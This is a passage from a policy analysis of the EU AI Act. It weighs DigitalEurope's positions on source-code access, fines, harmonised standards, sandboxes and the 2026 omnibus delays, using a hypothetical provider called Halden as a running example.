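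The trade argument supports an exception only for the companies those agreements protect. The security argument is stronger, but DigitalEurope gave no example of a leak, and the Act obliges authorities to keep information confidential and secure. CMS also doubts that the power is useful, because the code may be huge, constantly changing and too difficult for most authorities to interpret. CMS would allow access only in extreme cases.

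Authorities sometimes need source code to find out why a system failed. If Halden's surgical robot failed to stop during an operation, tests might reproduce the failure without showing why the stop command never reached the arm. The code could show why, and the only other evidence might be documents Halden wrote itself. But code alone often explains little about a neural network, because much of its behaviour comes from training, which is a reason to use the power to demand code rarely. DigitalEurope asked in 2023 that authorities request only necessary data and delete it afterwards, which would make access less risky without ending it.

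**Remedies.** Since 2021, DigitalEurope has asked for EU-wide safeguards against disproportionate or unjustified decisions by national authorities. In 2023 it supported Parliament's proposal for an explicit right to complain about supervisory authorities and to challenge them in court. It was more cautious about collective redress, which lets groups of people bring claims together, and warned against interfering with national liability law.

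The final Act gives companies some protection. EU market surveillance law requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions, explain how to appeal and normally hear the company first, and the AI Act requires judicial remedies against fines. But a company has to appeal in the courts of the country that acted against it, and some countries' courts are slower than others. The company also cannot start the Commission's review of a national measure itself. If a product is ordered off the market for a year, a successful appeal may come too late to save the business. DigitalEurope's request for common safeguards is therefore stronger than its request to delete powers. An EU-wide time limit for urgent appeals would help companies while still letting authorities act against a dangerous system.

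### Fines

The Commission's 2021 proposal set the highest fine at €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Pratt, Werkmeister and colleagues explain in *The EU’s proposed AI Regulation* that this maximum covered both banned practices and breaches of the data governance rules. Lawmakers raised the maximum for banned practices to 7% but lowered it for data governance to 3%, the same as for other high-risk duties. The lowest tier, 1%, is for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 101 sets a separate maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

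Each maximum fine is set as both a sum in euros and a share of turnover. The higher figure normally applies, but under Article 99 the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies. The table compares Halden, assuming a turnover of €2 billion, with a firm of 20 people and a turnover of €4 million.

| Rule | Ceiling | Halden | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €280,000 |
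| AI Act: high-risk and most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €120,000 |
| AI Act: misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €40,000 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €15 million |
| GDPR: most serious breaches | €20 million or 4% | €80 million | €20 million |
| 2021 proposal: highest tier | €30 million or 6% | €120 million | €30 million |

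These are maximums, and actual fines should reflect the gravity of the breach. If the small firm develops a general-purpose model, its maximum fine would be almost four times its annual turnover, because Article 101 in the 2024 text sets no lower maximum for small companies. But for an ordinary high-risk breach, its maximum is far lower than under the GDPR.

DigitalEurope did not name a preferred maximum fine in its papers of 2021, 2023, June 2025 or April 2026. It came closest in 2021, when it asked for penalties to be consistent between countries and in line with "existing practices" under laws such as the GDPR. If it meant the maximum amounts, this implied cutting the proposed limit from 6% of turnover to the GDPR's 4%, but it may have meant the way authorities calculate fines. The adopted Act sets a higher maximum than the GDPR for banned practices and a lower one for most other breaches.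 These maximums are the same in every country, but each country writes its own penalty rules within them, so similar breaches could still lead to different fines.

In 2023 DigitalEurope asked for leniency towards formal breaches, especially by small firms and start-ups. An example of a formal breach is a missing CE marking, the label that declares a product compliant, on an otherwise safe system. Article 83 partly meets this request by requiring the authority to first give the provider time to correct such a fault. The provider can still be fined, and the same 3% ceiling applies to a missing marking and a dangerous system.

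DigitalEurope also wanted authorities to consider whether product-safety law already penalised a similar breach. Article 99 requires them to take account of fines that other authorities have imposed for the same conduct, but does not forbid a second fine. For systems that also fall under the Digital Services Act, the omnibus adds that the total fines should remain proportionate. If a fault in Halden's robot breached both the AI Act and medical-device law, two authorities could still impose fines, but the second would have to take the first fine into account.

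## Guidance and standards before obligations apply

DigitalEurope argues that the high-risk rules should not apply until harmonised standards, Commission guidance and working national authorities are in place. Without a harmonised standard, Halden has to choose its own accuracy tests for its hiring tool and hope that authorities in Italy, Latvia and Ireland accept them, when those authorities have no common standard to judge them by either. DigitalEurope and its national members warned in December 2022 that companies and market surveillance authorities were heading into "uncharted territory".

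In February 2026, DigitalEurope wrote that without standards, guidance and authorities, "compliance is not realistically possible". It had been more careful in June 2025, when it acknowledged in a footnote that the Act lets companies prove compliance by other methods if there are no harmonised standards, although this can be a heavier burden. Opponents of delay can likewise argue that missing standards don't make compliance impossible.

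Missing authorities make the case for delay stronger for products under Annex I than for most Annex III uses. Halden can assess its hiring tool itself, but its surgical robot needs a notified body. If too few countries have named the notifying authorities that approve these bodies, Halden may find nobody able to assess the robot, however well it has prepared.

### Four versions of the request

In 2021 DigitalEurope asked for a longer transition than the draft law offered. In October 2023 it specified at least 48 months and asked for standards to be ready "well before" the requirements took effect. It pointed to the EU's medical device rules, where problems with product assessments had led the Commission to propose extending the transition by at least three and a half years. The final AI Act allowed about 24 months for Annex III uses and 36 for products under Annex I.

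The June 2025 paper replaced the fixed period with a rule that any requirement with a harmonised standard in preparation would apply only 12 months after that standard was published. In DigitalEurope's example, if a standard became available on 2 July 2026, the corresponding requirement would apply from 2 July 2027. The rule would work automatically, so lawmakers would not have to pass repeated emergency postponements, as they had for medical devices.

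In November 2025 the Commission proposed its own delay as part of the AI omnibus. As DigitalEurope described it, the rules would apply by default from December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I, but the Commission could trigger them earlier, within six months, if it decided that companies had adequate support. DigitalEurope called the link to standards "conceptually sound" but didn't want the dates to depend on the Commission's judgement.

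In February 2026, DigitalEurope responded by asking for a separate law containing only the delay, with those two dates as the default, which Parliament and Council would adopt under an accelerated procedure. It argued that bundling the delay with other amendments would force lawmakers to choose "urgency over quality", because the whole package had to pass before August 2026. DigitalEurope also had a tactical reason to separate them, because it wanted far more changes to the Act than the Commission had proposed and the deadline left little time to win them.

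Fixed dates meant giving up the guarantee of 12 months after each standard. DigitalEurope still said companies typically need at least 12 months, but it now counted them from the standard's formal citation rather than its publication.

### The 12-month rule and the actual standards

The European Commission checks each finished standard against the Act before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only after it is cited.

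The standards are well behind schedule. According to Marcelin's timeline, updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates. DigitalEurope attributes the delay to the novelty of the law. Serious work could start only once lawmakers had settled the text, and the drafters could not simply adapt international standards because the Act reflects European priorities.

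In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to publish standards faster. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final formal vote if national members support it at the enquiry stage, when they and other interested parties comment. The committee then addresses those comments in a second version, which it starts preparing as soon as the first is published. Companies get a standard sooner, but they may have to adapt to the second version soon after.

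The first standard completed was EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers of AI systems must have. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Marcelin found that the other standards were still in development that month. They include standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to a July data sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

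The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is one of the most important still missing. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists the standard's publication date as 30 March 2027. That date may slip, since the draft reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, almost 15 months after the due date listed there. The German standards body DIN (2026) was collecting public comments on the draft until 11 November.

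The table applies DigitalEurope's rule to these two standards.

| Standard | Start of the 12 months | Requirement would bind from |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management, from publication | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| Quality management, from citation | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| Risk management, from planned publication | 30 March 2027 | 30 March 2028 |

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027. Halden therefore has slightly more time to adopt the quality management standard than under DigitalEurope's rule, but less time for the risk management standard, about eight months from its planned publication. If the Commission again takes about three months to cite the standard, Halden will have only five months after the citation. Makers of products under Annex I have until August 2028, so they should get their 12 months whether the period starts at publication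 or citation.

The rule would also have made the Act's requirements apply at different times. Article 17 makes risk management part of a provider's quality management system, yet an authority inspecting Halden in late 2027 could have enforced the requirement for the overall system but not for risk management, one of its main parts. Since the rule had no final date, a requirement whose standard never appeared would never have applied. Industry experts help to write these standards, so some companies would have had a say in when their own obligations began. Companies also have a reason to finish the standards, because they want the legal protection that standards give. Still, a final date would have avoided the problem, as do the fixed dates that DigitalEurope accepted in 2026.

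Standards will not settle every disagreement between authorities. The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Halden and a competitor could both follow it and accept different error rates in similar hiring tools. Authorities would still examine the same process and the same kind of documents, but that is a narrower benefit than DigitalEurope's argument suggests.

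### Guidelines, sandboxes and grace periods

DigitalEurope supported Commission guidelines in 2023 but wanted officials to develop them with industry and others so that they would be "realistic and fit for purpose". By February 2026 its main complaint was that the guidance was late. The Commission had finished guidelines on banned practices and on the definition of an AI system, but companies were still waiting for most of the guidance on high-risk systems.

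The Commission promised much of this for 2026. In January, its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) listed planned guidance on high-risk classification, the high-risk requirements, transparency, serious incidents and the exemptions for research. By mid-June, the Commission had released the classification guidelines in draft, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). Companies need to settle classification first because it determines whether the high-risk duties apply. A provider that can't tell whether its product is high-risk can't sensibly budget for compliance, so this delay supports DigitalEurope's case better than most other delays do.

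Companies can also get answers early through **regulatory sandboxes**, where they test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. DigitalEurope has asked since 2022 for sandboxes that help companies prepare for compliance, and since 2023 for a presumption of conformity for systems that complete the process successfully. Under the 2024 text, the authority only issues written proof of the tests, which others must take "positively into account". A presumption would make sandboxes more attractive, but it would also give one national authority's judgement great weight in every other country, even if that authority has few specialists. The omnibus gave countries until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, four months before the Annex III rules apply.

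The transparency rules in Article 50 require providers of generative AI to mark their output as artificial. The Commission proposed six extra months for systems already on the market. DigitalEurope asked for 12 months, and for the extension to cover the other main transparency duties too, including those of deployers (organisations that use AI systems). It argued that a deployer can't label content properly until its supplier has built the marking tools and the Commission has explained what it expects.

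DigitalEurope wanted the grace period to last until August 2027, but lawmakers shortened it to 2 December 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). That deadline, four months after the marking duty began to apply to new systems, has now passed. The grace period covers only providers' marking duty, so deployers did not get the extra time DigitalEurope had requested for them.

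The AI literacy duty already applied, but DigitalEurope wanted a grace period matching the delay for high-risk systems, during which authorities would issue no new guidance or reporting expectations. This is one of its weaker requests, because training staff doesn't depend on harmonised standards and DigitalEurope itself said that many companies had already acted. In a footnote to the same passage, it also asked the Commission to "further develop practical guidance" on literacy, without saying how this fitted with a halt to new guidance.

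The omnibus softened the duty instead of suspending it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. EU lawmakers explained in the recitals that strict obligations did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones most. The AI Board is also to recommend common AI literacy objectives for the Commission and national governments, so companies may still see some of the extra initiatives DigitalEurope wanted to prevent.

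### Common specifications and the monitoring template

DigitalEurope asks for clarity but opposes two tools that the Commission could use to provide it. One is the Commission's power to adopt common specifications. In 2023 DigitalEurope wanted this power "strictly limited, if not excluded". By 2025 it wanted lawmakers to delete Article 41, which contains the power, and it repeated the request in 2026.

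DigitalEurope would rather fix the standards process than provide a substitute for it, and gives two main reasons. First, companies have less incentive to commit experts and money to standards committees if the Commission may replace the result with its own text. Second, it expects specifications written by officials to be harder to apply and further from international practice than those written by industry.

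The first reason is weaker because common specifications are only a fallback, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirements. A company might then have to adapt twice, which is a real burden, but the accelerated standards may impose the same burden. The threat of common specifications could also push a slow committee to finish its standards.

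Deleting the Commission's power to adopt common specifications would have been especially risky in combination with the 12-month rule of June 2025. If a standard had been late, the Commission could not have issued a technical text of its own, and the rule would have delayed the requirement.

Relying on standards alone also gives more influence to the people who write them. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, based on an inquiry that also covered how inclusive the process is (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Common specifications would not automatically be more open, but elected governments and the Commission would be accountable for them.

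The template for providers' monitoring plans is a smaller matter. DigitalEurope objected that a single format would not suit very different systems, and that companies would have little chance to shape the implementing act that prescribed it. It also noted that customers may refuse to share the data the provider needs. For example, an employer using Halden's hiring tool might not let Halden collect records about its applicants, and Halden could not then complete a template that required them.

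A company can want to know what the law requires and still object to the Commission dictating the form of its paperwork. But a shared template would have helped authorities compare plans and small firms write them. The Commission's omnibus proposal replaced it with non-binding guidance, which DigitalEurope "strongly" supported. Guidance can include an optional template, which would meet most of the need. DigitalEurope went further and asked lawmakers to stop requiring a detailed description of the monitoring system in the technical documentation, which would leave authorities with less to check.

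Both tools are binding implementing acts, whereas DigitalEurope consistently prefers voluntary standards and guidelines that industry helps to write. These can also be clear, but they give companies more control over the content.

### The case against delay

After the August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities passed, 31 organisations sent the Commission and EU heads of government an open letter, *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, available from the digital rights group epicenter.works. The signatories included European Digital Rights, Access Now and the European Disability Forum. Like DigitalEurope, they noted that most countries were late, but they drew the opposite conclusion.

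The signatories described a "vicious cycle of delays", in which talk of postponing the Act makes governments hesitate because they fear their work will be wasted if the law changes. The lack of authorities then becomes a reason to postpone the Act. On this view, a delay rewards the institutions that missed their deadlines and harms people who have done nothing wrong. The signatories asked the Commission to use its powers against late governments, and asked those governments to pass the necessary laws that year and fund their authorities properly.

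They also say that, in the meantime, people harmed by an AI system have nowhere to complain, countries without penalty laws cannot fine anyone, and notified bodies cannot start work until notifying authorities are in place. The letter is less accurate when it says nobody can enforce the rules on general-purpose models because national authorities are missing. Enforcing those rules was always the Commission's job, starting in August 2026.

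There is little evidence for the cycle itself. The signatories quoted no government that had slowed down because of a possible delay, and Pinto's survey found more ordinary causes, such as disputes over powers. The signatories also blamed industry for most of the delay to standards, without showing how industry caused it. But their point about incentives doesn't depend on who was at fault. Governments and standards bodies that have seen one deadline postponed have less reason to worry about missing the next.

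The harm to individuals is easier to show. If Halden's tool wrongly rejects someone in 2027, that person can still rely on data protection and discrimination law. But Halden does not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on testing, data quality and human oversight, which might have prevented the error.

Some of the effect of delay is permanent because of the Act's "legacy clause", which generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. Each month of delay therefore exempts more systems. Halden could launch its hiring tool in November 2027, keep the design unchanged and stay outside most of the high-risk rules. DigitalEurope wants this protection written firmly into Article 111 so that it also covers later copies of the same model. It argues that companies selling software or products with long development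 cycles need that certainty. From the 31 organisations' point of view, the change would make the harm from delay greater and longer-lasting.

### The new dates

Parliament adopted the AI omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III would have begun to apply.

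| High-risk rules | Original date | New date | Time since the Act entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 40 months |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 48 months |

Manufacturers under Annex I got the 48 months that DigitalEurope had requested in 2023, and providers of Annex III systems got 40. Both dates match the defaults DigitalEurope asked for in February 2026. Annex III systems received the longer extension, 16 months compared with 12 for Annex I, although most of their providers don't need a notified body.

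Lawmakers also accepted much of DigitalEurope's diagnosis. In the second recital, they blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected", though they did not say that compliance was impossible.

However, they rejected the separate law and kept the delay and the other amendments together. The omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication. DigitalEurope had calculated an average of 20 months for EU laws, so its warning about haste was reasonable. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time.

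That is too harsh on some points, because the same law took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and narrowed the definition of a safety component, and DigitalEurope had wanted both changes in some form. The law also requires the Commission to write guidance that helps makers of other regulated products meet the high-risk requirements with as little extra burden as possible. A separate delay would have given DigitalEurope more time to argue for further changes, but it would also have removed the deadline that got these adopted by July.
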